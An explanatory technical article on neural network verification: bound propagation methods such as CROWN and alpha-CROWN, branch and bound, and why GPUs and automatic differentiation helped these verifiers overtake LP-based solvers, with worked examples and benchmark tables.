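# How GPUs and automatic differentiation shaped neural network verifiers

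## What does a neural network verifier compute, and what do GPUs and tensor libraries offer it?

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given region. It reasons about the whole region at once, so it can cover bad inputs that ordinary testing misses because nobody thought to try them. The best-known early test case is a family of 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks, including that they always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

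Between about 2018 and 2021, verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer overtook those that hand the problem to general-purpose solvers running on ordinary processors (CPUs). The newer verifiers use the same graphics processors (GPUs) and software that people use to train networks.

### The problem

A verifier is given a network f that outputs a single number, and a region C of inputs. It has to show that f(x) > 0 for every x in C. Usually C is a box around some example x₀, containing every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small ε. If x₀ is a photograph, the box contains every picture made by brightening or darkening each pixel by at most ε.

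"This image keeps its label" can be rewritten in that form. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The label holds throughout the box if the correct class's score stays above every other score. With ten classes, this means nine differences must stay positive. Each difference is a linear function of the scores, so one extra linear layer can compute all nine. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, then add max-pooling units that pick out the smallest difference. The enlarged network has one output, and the label holds exactly when that output is positive everywhere in the box. Verification thus becomes minimizing f over C. If the minimum is positive, the property holds, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

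The activation function makes the minimization hard. Most of this literature deals with the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose the verifier has a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's input z within the region. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU always returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it always returns zero. In either case it is linear over the region and is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier has to allow for both positive and negative inputs. With N unstable ReLUs there are up to 2^N combinations of cases, each an easy linear problem. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so the worst case is about 2 × 10^90 linear problems. Katz and colleagues proved the general problem NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist. Real instances are often much easier, because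 many ReLUs are stable when the region is small.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every question given enough time. Many useful programs are sound but incomplete. They compute a number guaranteed to lie at or below the true minimum of f, report success if that number is positive, and otherwise report nothing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the field's annual competition. SuperSimple returns "unknown" whenever its bounds are too loose, so it is sound and incomplete, rounding errors aside. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the network at many points and searches for violations near the extremes. It can report that a property holds because it found no violation, and its developer describes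 those answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Two families of method

One family of verifiers encodes the network as a set of constraints and passes them to a solver. Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas over a theory such as arithmetic. It extends the simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs (LPs), which are problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the input and one for the output, and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) continues this line of work with a framework for convolutional networks.

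A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues use an encoding from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ that is either 0 or 1. If h is the ReLU's output, the constraints are h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ and h ≤ z − l(1 − δ). They force h = 0 when δ = 0 and h = z when δ = 1. An off-the-shelf MILP solver can then solve the encoded problem.

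Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, combined two solvers in a tool known as Planet. A SAT solver, which handles yes-or-no variables, chooses a case for one ReLU after another. Before each choice an LP solver checks whether any input could still satisfy all the constraints. If none could, the SAT solver records the offending combination and never tries it again. For the ReLUs that still have no case, the LP needs some linear stand-in, and Ehlers used three inequalities that nearly everyone in the field has used since:

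- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name "triangle relaxation". The graph of the ReLU lies inside the triangle, so the minimum of the relaxed problem cannot exceed the true minimum, which makes the bound sound. The triangle's area is u|l|/2, so tighter bounds on the hidden neurons (the intermediate bounds) give a tighter relaxation. Letting δ in the MILP encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the same triangle.

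A toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows how the triangle relaxation can give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, both between −2 and 2, and two hidden ReLUs whose inputs are x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂. The output y is minus the sum of the two ReLU outputs, and the task is to prove y > −5. Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU's input between −4 and 4, so each output lies between 0 and 4, and y ≥ −8, which is too weak to prove the property. Intervals lose the connection between the two neurons, whose outputs can never both be positive. The triangle keeps this connection by bounding each output in terms of x₁ and x₂. With l = −4 and u = 4, the first output is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2 and the second at most −(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 2. The inputs cancel in the sum, so y ≥ −4, which proves the property. Here −4 is also the exact minimum of y.

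The other family, bound propagation, uses no solver. It computes guaranteed bounds on the output by passing intervals, or more usefully linear inequalities, through the layers. The interval calculation above is its crudest form. The stronger versions keep the upper side of the triangle but replace the two lower sides with a single line αz, with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1. They end with a linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box can be found with simple arithmetic. Bound propagation is less precise than solving an LP, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report in *Fast and Complete* that researchers generally thought its bounds too loose to compete with LPs in complete verification.

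Neither the triangle nor a propagated bound settles every question alone. Complete verifiers get there by branch and bound, which divides a hard problem into easier ones:

1. Compute a lower bound on f over the region. If it is positive, the property holds.
2. Otherwise look for an input with f(x) ≤ 0. If one turns up, the property is false.
3. Otherwise pick an unstable ReLU and make two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. (Cutting the input box in two also works.)
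4. Bound each subproblem, discard the ones with a positive bound, and go on splitting the rest until none remain or a counterexample appears.

Each split makes one ReLU linear, so the bounds tend to tighten as the search goes deeper. Once the search has fixed a case for every unstable ReLU, the subproblem is an ordinary LP. Xu and colleagues point out that no input can produce some combinations of cases, because the cases contradict each other, and that the procedure is complete only if the bounding method can detect this. An LP solver detects these contradictions automatically, but simple bound propagation does not.

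Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Planet are special cases of branch and bound. Seen this way, much of the difference between the two families lies in the bounding step. A verifier can solve an LP at every node of the search, which is slow but gives a fairly tight bound, or propagate inequalities, which is fast but gives a looser bound and may require many more splits. Which is better depends on how long each bound takes to compute, and that depends on the machine.

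### What a GPU does well and badly

According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips, a CPU is designed to run a single sequence of operations, called a thread, as fast as possible, and can run a few tens of threads in parallel. A GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel, each more slowly, but does much more work in total. It uses more of its transistors for arithmetic, while a CPU uses more for caches and for controlling the flow of the program. The H200, a data-center GPU, has 132 multiprocessors, each with 128 units for 32-bit arithmetic, or nearly 17,000 units in total, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024). Each multiprocessor also has four tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices.

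These units do not work independently. According to Pai (2026), *GPU Performance*, each instruction performs 32 operations at once, one for each thread in a group called a warp. Lecture slides from Purdue University add that the threads of a warp can never carry out different instructions at the same time. When an "if" sends some threads one way and some the other, the hardware runs the two branches in turn, leaving part of the warp idle. NVIDIA's programming guide *Writing SIMT Kernels* says that keeping such splits rare can improve performance substantially.

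Memory access also needs to be regular to be fast. A warp reads quickly when its threads read neighboring addresses, which is about ten times faster than scattered access, according to older lecture slides by Loiacono. Moving data between the GPU and the CPU is slower still. The H200 reads its own memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, but its link to the CPU carries only 128 gigabytes per second, about 37 times less. More processing units don't speed up a long chain of steps in which each step needs the previous result, because the chain can run only as fast as a single slow thread.

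GPUs work best when they apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, especially when multiplying two large dense matrices. Bound propagation consists largely of such multiplications, and branch and bound produces many independent subproblems that a program can stack into one array (a batch) and process together. The simplex algorithm seems much less suited to a GPU because each step depends on the last.

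### What a tensor library adds

Programming a GPU directly is difficult. A tensor library hides most of that work behind operations on large numerical arrays, called tensors, such as addition, multiplication and convolution. The most important one here is PyTorch. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) explain in *PyTorch* that the library has CPU and GPU versions of its operations and that users write ordinary Python. The CPU runs the loops and decisions and queues array operations for the GPU without waiting for them to finish. With large arrays, this keeps the GPU busy even though Python is slow. However, the CPU has to wait when the program needs to read a result before deciding what to do next. By 2019 PyTorch was widely used by machine learning researchers, and 296 submissions to that year's ICLR, a leading conference, mentioned it.

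The library also computes derivatives. Automatic differentiation treats a program as a record of elementary operations, each with a known derivative, and combines these by the chain rule. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) works through the function ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. The logarithm contributes 1/2 to the derivative with respect to x₁, the product contributes 5 and the sine nothing, so the answer is 5.5, accurate to machine precision. Estimating derivatives by changing each input slightly and measuring the change in the output is inexact and takes a separate run for every input. Symbolic differentiation, which manipulates formulas, is exact but can produce expressions of exponential size. PyTorch uses the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, which goes through the record backwards and computes the derivatives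 of one output with respect to all inputs in a single pass.

Tensor libraries provide automatic differentiation for training networks, where it computes derivatives with respect to the weights. A verifier keeps the weights fixed, but its bounds contain other free parameters, such as the slopes α. Derivatives with respect to these parameters show which direction to move them to tighten the bounds.

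### From solvers to GPUs

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers handled perhaps one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex, Planet and the MILP encoding all date from 2017. CROWN, a representative method for propagating linear bounds, followed in 2018. In 2020, Xu and colleagues replaced most of the linear programs in branch and bound with bound propagation on a GPU. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) then brought the split constraints into the propagation itself. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won VNN-COMP in 2021 and came first again in 2026. The competition lets each team choose among cloud machines of equal cost, with or without a GPU. In 2025, four of the seven ranked tools ran on a GPU machine (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, ten of the thirteen did, including the top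 eight.

That count somewhat overstates how much verifiers rely on GPUs. NNV, the fifth-placed tool of 2026, uses its GPU for only one method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, and α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Even so, most teams now choose the GPU when the options cost the same.

It is much less clear why the tools built on bound propagation came out ahead. Wang and colleagues report speedups of up to three orders of magnitude over branch and bound with LPs, but their comparison changes both the bounding method and the processor, so it doesn't separate their effects. Perhaps bound propagation won because it happened to suit chips and libraries that other people had built for training, an example of what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Or the algorithms may have become better, and would have won on CPUs too, only more slowly.

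## Why does bound propagation run well on a tensor library?

Bound propagation consists almost entirely of matrix products and entry-by-entry arithmetic, which tensor libraries do fast. It uses these operations because its standard form works backward from the output to the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced one version, called CROWN. DeepPoly, published in 2019, reaches the same precision by backsubstitution.

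### The backward pass

The network alternates ReLUs with linear layers, which compute z = Wh + b from the outputs h of the layer before. Suppose for now that the verifier already has bounds l and u on the input of every hidden ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs plus a constant:

f = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + c

The verifier has to replace each h with a linear function of z without increasing the right-hand side. An unstable ReLU satisfies αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and these two bounds are the candidate lines. If a₁ is positive, a smaller h₁ makes f smaller, so the verifier uses the lower line; it uses the upper line if a₁ is negative, because a larger h₁ then makes f smaller. For a stable ReLU, h is exactly z or exactly 0, so no choice is needed.

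The full procedure is:

1. Start with the row of output weights a and the output bias c.
2. Multiply each coefficient by the slope of its line, which is α for a positive coefficient and u/(u − l) for a negative one. The upper line also has a constant term, −ul/(u − l). For each negative coefficient, multiply that term by the coefficient and add the result to c.
3. The bound now reads a·z + c. Since z = Wh + b, with h now standing for the layer before, add a·b to c and replace a with aW.
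4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the bound reads a·x + c, where x is the input.
5. Minimize over the box. The worst input takes x₀ − ε in every coordinate with a positive coefficient and x₀ + ε in every coordinate with a negative one, so the minimum is a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c.

The same steps with the two lines swapped give an upper bound on f. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, because step 2 works for any function that fits between two lines over a known range, not just the ReLU.

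### A worked example

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the function

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.5

The −x₁ term is a direct connection that skips the hidden layer. Going through the sign cases shows that f equals 0.5 plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The true minimum is therefore 0.5, at the origin, so f > 0 everywhere.

Interval arithmetic can't prove it. Each ReLU's input lies between −2 and 2, so each output lies between 0 and 2. The smallest total these bounds allow is 0 + 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

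In the backward pass both ReLUs have coefficient 1, so both get their lower lines:

f ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.5 = (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂ + 0.5

By step 5, the minimum over the box is 0.5 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|. This is −0.5 whether both slopes are 0 or both are 1, which is no better than intervals. CROWN picks slope 1 when u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. Here u and |l| are both 2, so the two slopes give the same area, and neither proves the property.

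*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses a different fixed rule, which sets every slope to u/(u − l). Here that slope is 1/2, so both coefficients become zero and the bound is 0.5, the true minimum. The rule is exact here mostly by luck. Without the −x₁ term, the true minimum is still 0.5, but slope 0 gives that exact bound, while slope 1/2 gives a bound of x₁ + 0.5, which falls to −0.5. In tests on larger networks, CROWN's rule certified input regions with radii up to 26% larger than those certified with slope u/(u − l). No fixed rule is best for every function, and later verifiers use derivatives to tune the slopes to each problem.

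Both ReLU coefficients in this example are positive, so the upper line never comes in. It does in a small network that Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) work through in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. There are two inputs, within 2 of the point (0, 1), and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. The first weight matrix has rows (2, 1) and (−3, 4), the second has rows (4, −2) and (2, 1), the output weights are (−2, 1), and there are no biases. The backward pass goes like this:

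- The input of the first ReLU in the last hidden layer lies between −36 and 28. Its coefficient is −2, so it gets the upper line, with slope 28/64. The coefficient becomes −0.875 and the constant −31.5. The second ReLU's input is never negative, so its coefficient stays at 1.
- Multiplying (−0.875, 1) by the second weight matrix gives (−1.5, 2.75).
- In the first hidden layer, the negative coefficient gets the upper line, with slope 7/12, and the positive one gets the lower line, with its slope set to 0. That leaves (−0.875, 0), and the constant falls to −35.875.
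- Multiplying by the first weight matrix gives (−1.75, −0.875). The minimum over the box is −42.

Interval arithmetic gives −56 for the same network, and the true minimum is −33.

### Arrays and batches

Step 3 is a matrix product. If the layer is a convolution, the product becomes a transposed convolution, which tensor libraries already include because training uses it to send gradients backward. Step 5 is a product and a sum of absolute values.

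The rule in step 2 contains an "if", which GPUs handle badly, but the code can avoid the branch by applying the same arithmetic to every entry, whatever its sign. It makes two copies of the row a, sets the negative entries to zero in the first and the positive entries to zero in the second, multiplies the first by the lower slopes and the second by the upper slopes, and adds the results.

Bound propagation only has to run in sequence from one layer to the next. A network with six layers needs about a dozen sequential operations, whether the layers have fifty neurons or five thousand, because widening a layer only makes the arrays bigger.

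The same operations can easily process more work at once, such as all nine score differences of a ten-class network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write these differences as a matrix and multiply it into the last layer's weights. The row a becomes a matrix A with nine useful rows, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

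Branch and bound adds another dimension to the arrays. When the search splits a ReLU, one subproblem sets that neuron's l to 0 and the other sets its u to 0. The verifier runs the same program with the same weights on both, and only some of the bounds differ. For a thousand subproblems, nine margins and a layer of 500 neurons, the array is 1,000 × 9 × 500. Step 2 uses separate slopes for each subproblem, but step 3 multiplies all 9,000 rows by the same W, so the library can treat them as one tall matrix. The program that bounds one subproblem can therefore bound a thousand with almost no change. An LP solver can't batch subproblems this way, because it may take quite different steps to solve two linear programs that differ in one bound.

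### Where the code came from

The first programs to compute such bounds on GPUs were mostly meant for training. A network trained in the ordinary way is usually easy to fool and hard to verify. Certified training tries to fix both problems by minimizing an upper bound on the worst error anywhere in a box around each training example, instead of the error on the example itself. The program then has to compute a bound for every example on every pass through the data, along with the bound's derivatives with respect to the weights.

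Linear programming is far too slow for computing bounds during training. Wong and Kolter trained for 100 passes over the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With only one linear program per image in each pass, that makes six million programs, which would take about 69 days at one second each.

Wong and Kolter avoided the solver by using the linear program's dual. Every linear program has this partner problem, and any feasible solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum, though not necessarily the best one. They showed that the dual of the triangle relaxation has the form of a neural network "almost identical to the backpropagation network", with one free slope α between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. With the slopes fixed at u/(u − l), one backward pass gives the bound. Every operation in that pass is differentiable, so an ordinary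 automatic differentiation library can compute the bound's gradients.

Their MNIST run took about five hours on a single GPU, processing roughly 330 images per second. It still required two to three orders of magnitude more computation than normal training. The resulting network had a test error of 1.80%, against 1.07% for a normal one, but no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could push its error above 5.82%. The strongest attack they tried raised its error to 4.11%, compared with 81.68% for the normal network.

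Other groups then tried bounds that took less computation. DiffAI (2018) trained networks with several kinds of bound, including plain intervals, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with reaching much larger networks than some other methods of the time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used intervals alone. Interval bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but training with a suitable loss and a careful schedule changes the network so that they become tight. The method beat more sophisticated ones on three standard image datasets.

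Early in interval training, the bounds are so loose that training can become unstable. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined intervals with CROWN in CROWN-IBP, which computes intervals going forward to bound the hidden neurons, then makes one CROWN pass backward from the output. In their own runs on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the best verified error was 8.47% with intervals alone and 7.02% with CROWN-IBP.

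In Xu and colleagues' comparison of earlier programs, where a program ran depended largely on its purpose. The four made for training (Wong and Kolter's, DiffAI, interval training and CROWN-IBP) used PyTorch or TensorFlow, ran on GPUs and gave differentiable bounds. None of the three made for verification was differentiable. CROWN and its predecessor Fast-Lin were numpy programs for the CPU, and the third was C++ with some GPU code.

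CROWN's formulas consist of matrix operations, but the method didn't need a GPU. Its first implementation ran on one CPU thread, to keep the comparison with other methods fair, and could still certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute. The GPU version came later, alongside the work on CROWN-IBP, in large part because people wanted to train with the method.

### One rule per operator

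All these programs had a practical problem. Someone had to derive the bounds by hand for each kind of network, and separate papers did so for residual networks, graph networks, recurrent networks and Transformers. Xu and colleagues compare this with the time before automatic differentiation, when researchers worked out the gradients of each new network themselves. Their library, auto_LiRPA, takes an existing PyTorch model and derives the bounds automatically. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, their name for this whole family of bounds.)

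The library treats the network as a graph in which each node is an operation and each edge carries one operation's result to another. Every node gets a matrix of coefficients, which starts at zero except at the output, where it is the identity matrix. The algorithm then works backward:

1. Count, for each node, how many of the operations that use its result still need processing.
2. Take a node whose count is zero, starting with the output, and apply that operation's bounding rule. The rule turns the node's coefficients into coefficients on its inputs, plus a constant.
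3. Add these to whatever coefficients the inputs already have, clear the node's own coefficients, and lower the inputs' counts by one.
4. Stop when only the graph's inputs have coefficients left, and minimize over the region.

The addition in step 3 handles branches in the network. In the worked example, the input feeds both the hidden layer and the direct connection. The hidden layer contributes the coefficients (α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂), the direct connection contributes (−1, 0), and their sum is the row found earlier. Backpropagation adds gradients from several paths in the same way.

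The rules themselves also correspond closely:

| Operation | Backpropagation | Backward bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer Wh + b | Multiply the gradient by W | Multiply the coefficients by W and add a·b to the constant |
| ReLU | Multiply by 1 if z > 0, otherwise by 0 | Multiply by the slope of the lower or upper line, depending on the coefficient's sign, and adjust the constant |
| Product of x and y | Multiply by y for x, and by x for y | Use a plane that bounds xy over the known ranges of x and y |
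| Result used in several places | Add the gradients | Add the coefficients |

The two calculations coincide when the region is so small that every ReLU is stable. All the slopes are then 0 or 1, and the coefficients that reach the input are the gradient of the output.

The rule for products made it possible to bound Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because these multiply computed quantities by each other. The last step, finding the minimum over the allowed inputs, can also be changed to suit the problem. Xu and colleagues bounded a Transformer that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, allowing up to six words to change to synonyms. This input region is a list of allowed words instead of a box, so they found the minimum by dynamic programming, deciding word by word which swaps lower it most. The procedure verified 38.7% of test sentences for a normally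 trained Transformer and 77.4% for one trained with the bounds. A network's weights are also inputs of the graph, so the same code can bound how much the loss changes when the weights change slightly.

### How far the comparison with backpropagation holds

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) built GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly in purpose-written GPU code. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, they reject the comparison, calling backpropagation "fundamentally different" from DeepPoly's backsubstitution. One reason they give is that backpropagation sends back a single number, the loss, to update weights, while backsubstitution sends back constraints. This difference has little bearing on how a program should organize the work, since both go through the graph in the same order and do similar arithmetic at each node.

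Their other, much stronger reason is that backpropagation starts only from the last layer, while DeepPoly starts from every layer. The derivative rule for a ReLU requires the neuron's value at one input, and a single forward pass provides these values for all neurons. The bounding rule requires l and u, which are themselves bounds over the whole region. The description of the backward pass above assumed they were known. CROWN and DeepPoly compute them by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output and running a backward pass from there.

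In a network with n linear layers of up to N neurons each, a backward pass from a hidden layer starts with one row per neuron, so A is an N × N matrix. Multiplying it by one N × N weight matrix takes on the order of N³ operations. A pass from layer k goes through k layers and takes on the order of kN³ operations, so the passes from all n layers take O(n²N³) in total. An ordinary forward pass for one input takes only about nN² operations, because it multiplies each weight matrix by a single vector. The backward passes together therefore take about nN times as many operations as the forward pass, and nN is roughly the number of neurons in the network.

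Xu and colleagues reach the same ratio and agree that a purely backward analysis can't scale to large graphs or be used for efficient training. Their library therefore offers ways to bound the hidden neurons that need less computation, and uses the backward pass only for the output. The table below shows the computation each option needs, in rough multiples of one forward pass, for a network with 784 inputs, six layers of about 500 neurons and ten outputs.

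| Bounds on hidden neurons | Bounds on the output | Cost grows with | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Intervals | Nothing (a constant factor) | 2 |
| Intervals | Backward pass | Number of outputs | 10 |
| Linear bounds passed forward | Backward pass | Number of inputs | 800 |
| Backward pass from every layer | Backward pass | Number of neurons | 3,000 |

In the third option, each neuron carries its own linear function of the inputs, so an image with many pixels makes every neuron expensive.

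For training, the second option can take even less computation. Xu and colleagues treat the loss itself as the network's output, so only one row has to be sent back, regardless of the number of classes. On four large networks for the image dataset CIFAR-10, a pass through the training data took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long as in normal training. In this form, computing the bound takes about as much work as computing a gradient, up to a constant factor.

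But the cheap version only works well on networks that suit it. Müller and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP, which bounds hidden neurons with intervals, with GPUPoly, which starts from every layer:

| MNIST network | Images tested | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified by GPUPoly | Median time, CROWN-IBP | Median time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 500, normal training | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 0.13 ms | 9.06 ms |
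| Large convolutional, trained with CROWN-IBP | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 0.19 ms | 2.92 ms |

On the network trained with CROWN-IBP, the extra passes prove only six more images out of nearly ten thousand. On the normally trained network, they raise the share of cases proven from zero to three quarters. A verifier that has to handle networks however they were trained usually needs good bounds on the hidden neurons, and computing those bounds takes far more computation than the comparison with backpropagation suggests.

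Even so, the measured gap on the normally trained network is a factor of 70, well below the roughly 300 that the operation counts suggest. This may be partly because GPUPoly skips neurons it has already shown to be stable. The compute-heavy passes also suit the GPU, because an N × N matrix uses far more of its capacity than ten rows do, and all the neurons in a layer can be processed together.

Convolutional layers are harder. A backward pass from the output starts with a few rows and can use the library's transposed convolution. For passes from a hidden convolution, Zhang and colleagues found no efficient GPU operation that combines the small filters of two neighboring layers. Programs of the time expanded at least one layer into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both approaches ran poorly on GPUs. Because the full matrices consist mostly of zeros, GPUPoly's developers wrote their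 own GPU code instead of using PyTorch.

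## What did automatic differentiation add beyond speed?

Automatic differentiation let verifiers compute tighter bounds. CROWN sets its slopes by a fixed rule, so running it on a GPU gives the same bounds as on a CPU, only faster. With derivatives, a verifier can instead adjust the slopes to the property it has to prove. *Fast and Complete* (Xu et al.) brought this method, now called α-CROWN, into complete verification.

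### Tuning the slopes

The lower line αz of an unstable ReLU never rises above the ReLU as long as α is between 0 and 1. When z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0. Every choice of slopes therefore gives a valid bound on the output, and the verifier only has to look for a good one:

1. Start from the slopes that CROWN's fixed rule gives, and run the backward pass to get a lower bound on f.
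2. If the bound is positive, stop. The property holds.
3. Otherwise use automatic differentiation to compute the derivative of the bound with respect to every slope.
4. Move each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, put it back at the nearer end. Then compute the bound again and return to step 2.

This procedure is projected gradient ascent. In the two-input example from the previous section, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ + 0.5, the lower bound was

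0.5 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|

CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a bound of −0.5. At that point, |α₁ + α₂ − 1| grows at rate 1 with either slope. The term |α₁ − α₂| is at its kink, where PyTorch uses 0 as the derivative. The derivative of the bound is therefore −1 for both slopes. A single step of size 0.5 takes them from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), where both absolute values are 0 and the bound is 0.5, which proves the property.

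With both slopes at 1, the backward pass ends with the linear function x₁ + 0.5, which is lowest at x₁ = −1. Neither ReLU has a positive input there, and for negative inputs a flatter line lies closer to the ReLU, so the slopes had to come down.

The step size affects how much the bound improves, but not whether it is sound. A step of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.1, which also proves the property. A step of 1 overshoots to (0, 0) and gives −0.5 again, which is valid but doesn't help. The verifier can keep the best bound so far and try smaller steps.

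Gradient-based tuning can also stop at any step and still give a valid bound. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the whole input region, then ten for each subproblem in the search. If a primal simplex solver stops early, it has a feasible point whose value is at or above the relaxed minimum, which doesn't establish a lower bound, though the dual simplex method does produce valid bounds along the way. Tuning was essential in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where computing large batches of untuned bounds was no faster overall than using an LP-based verifier.

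### Why tuned bounds can beat a linear program

If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best slopes match the LP's bound but cannot improve on it. The triangle relaxation has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Adding (1 − α) times h ≥ 0 to α times h ≥ z gives h ≥ αz, so choosing a slope means choosing how much weight each side gets. By LP duality, the best weights on all the constraints give exactly the LP's minimum. Wang and colleagues show that if μ and γ are the optimal dual variables for h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, the best slope is γ/(μ + γ).

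Xu and colleagues found that bounds with tuned slopes could be tighter than the LP bound. The intermediate bounds also come from backward passes, so they depend on slopes too. Automatic differentiation also computes derivatives through these intermediate bounds, so gradient ascent can tighten the relaxation itself while it improves the output bound.

A small extension of the example shows how. Call the function above v, feed it into one more ReLU, and let the output be

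y = v − ReLU(v) + 0.1

Since v is never below 0.5, ReLU(v) always equals v and y is 0.1 everywhere. To relax the new ReLU, the verifier first needs bounds on v. With slopes of 1, CROWN finds that v lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so it treats the ReLU as unstable and uses the upper line (5/6)(v + 0.5). That gives y ≥ v/6 − 0.317, and the final bound depends on what the method can prove about v:

| Method | Lower bound on v used to relax the new ReLU | Lower bound on y |
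|---|---|---|
| CROWN, all slopes 1 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| LP with CROWN's intermediate bounds | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| Slopes tuned in the final pass only | −0.5 | −0.23 |
| Slopes tuned in every pass | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The LP's constraints imply v ≥ 0.5, but its triangle for the new ReLU still covers the range from −0.5 to 2.5. The solver can't redraw the triangle while it runs, because treating the intermediate bounds as variables would make the problem nonlinear. Gradient ascent can adjust these bounds as it runs because it doesn't need the problem to be linear. Raising the lower bound on v raises the bound on y, and the step from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) raises the lower bound on v to 0.5, which makes the ReLU stable and removes the relaxation error.

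Xu and colleagues plotted the same effect on a real network. At first, an LP built from untuned intermediate bounds gave much tighter bounds than bound propagation. As the slopes improved, bound propagation quickly became tighter than that LP. A new LP built from the tuned intermediate bounds was slightly tighter still.

Wang and colleagues measured how many images each method could verify. These are their results for a small convolutional MNIST network, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and 200 test images:

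| Method | Images verified | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0% | 0.1 s |
| LP with CROWN's intermediate bounds | 3.5% | 22 s |
| Tuned slopes | 14.0% | 2.7 s |
| LP with the tuned intermediate bounds | 14.0% | 40 s |

Once the intermediate bounds were good, solving an LP on top of them verified nothing more. But this network was the most favorable case. On six CIFAR-10 networks, tuning verified at most 1.5 percentage points more than plain CROWN. Compared with the LP that used CROWN's intermediate bounds, tuning verified the same percentage on four networks and at most one point more on the other two.

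Wang and colleagues' statement that an LP cannot tighten intermediate bounds in this way holds only for a single LP. A verifier could solve a separate LP for each bound of each hidden neuron, layer by layer, and by the duality argument above, the results would be at least as tight as those from any choice of slopes. In the toy network, one extra LP that minimizes v returns 0.5. But this approach takes two LPs for each unstable neuron, so several thousand for even a modest network. Derivatives let verifiers approach bounds that were already possible in principle, using less computation.

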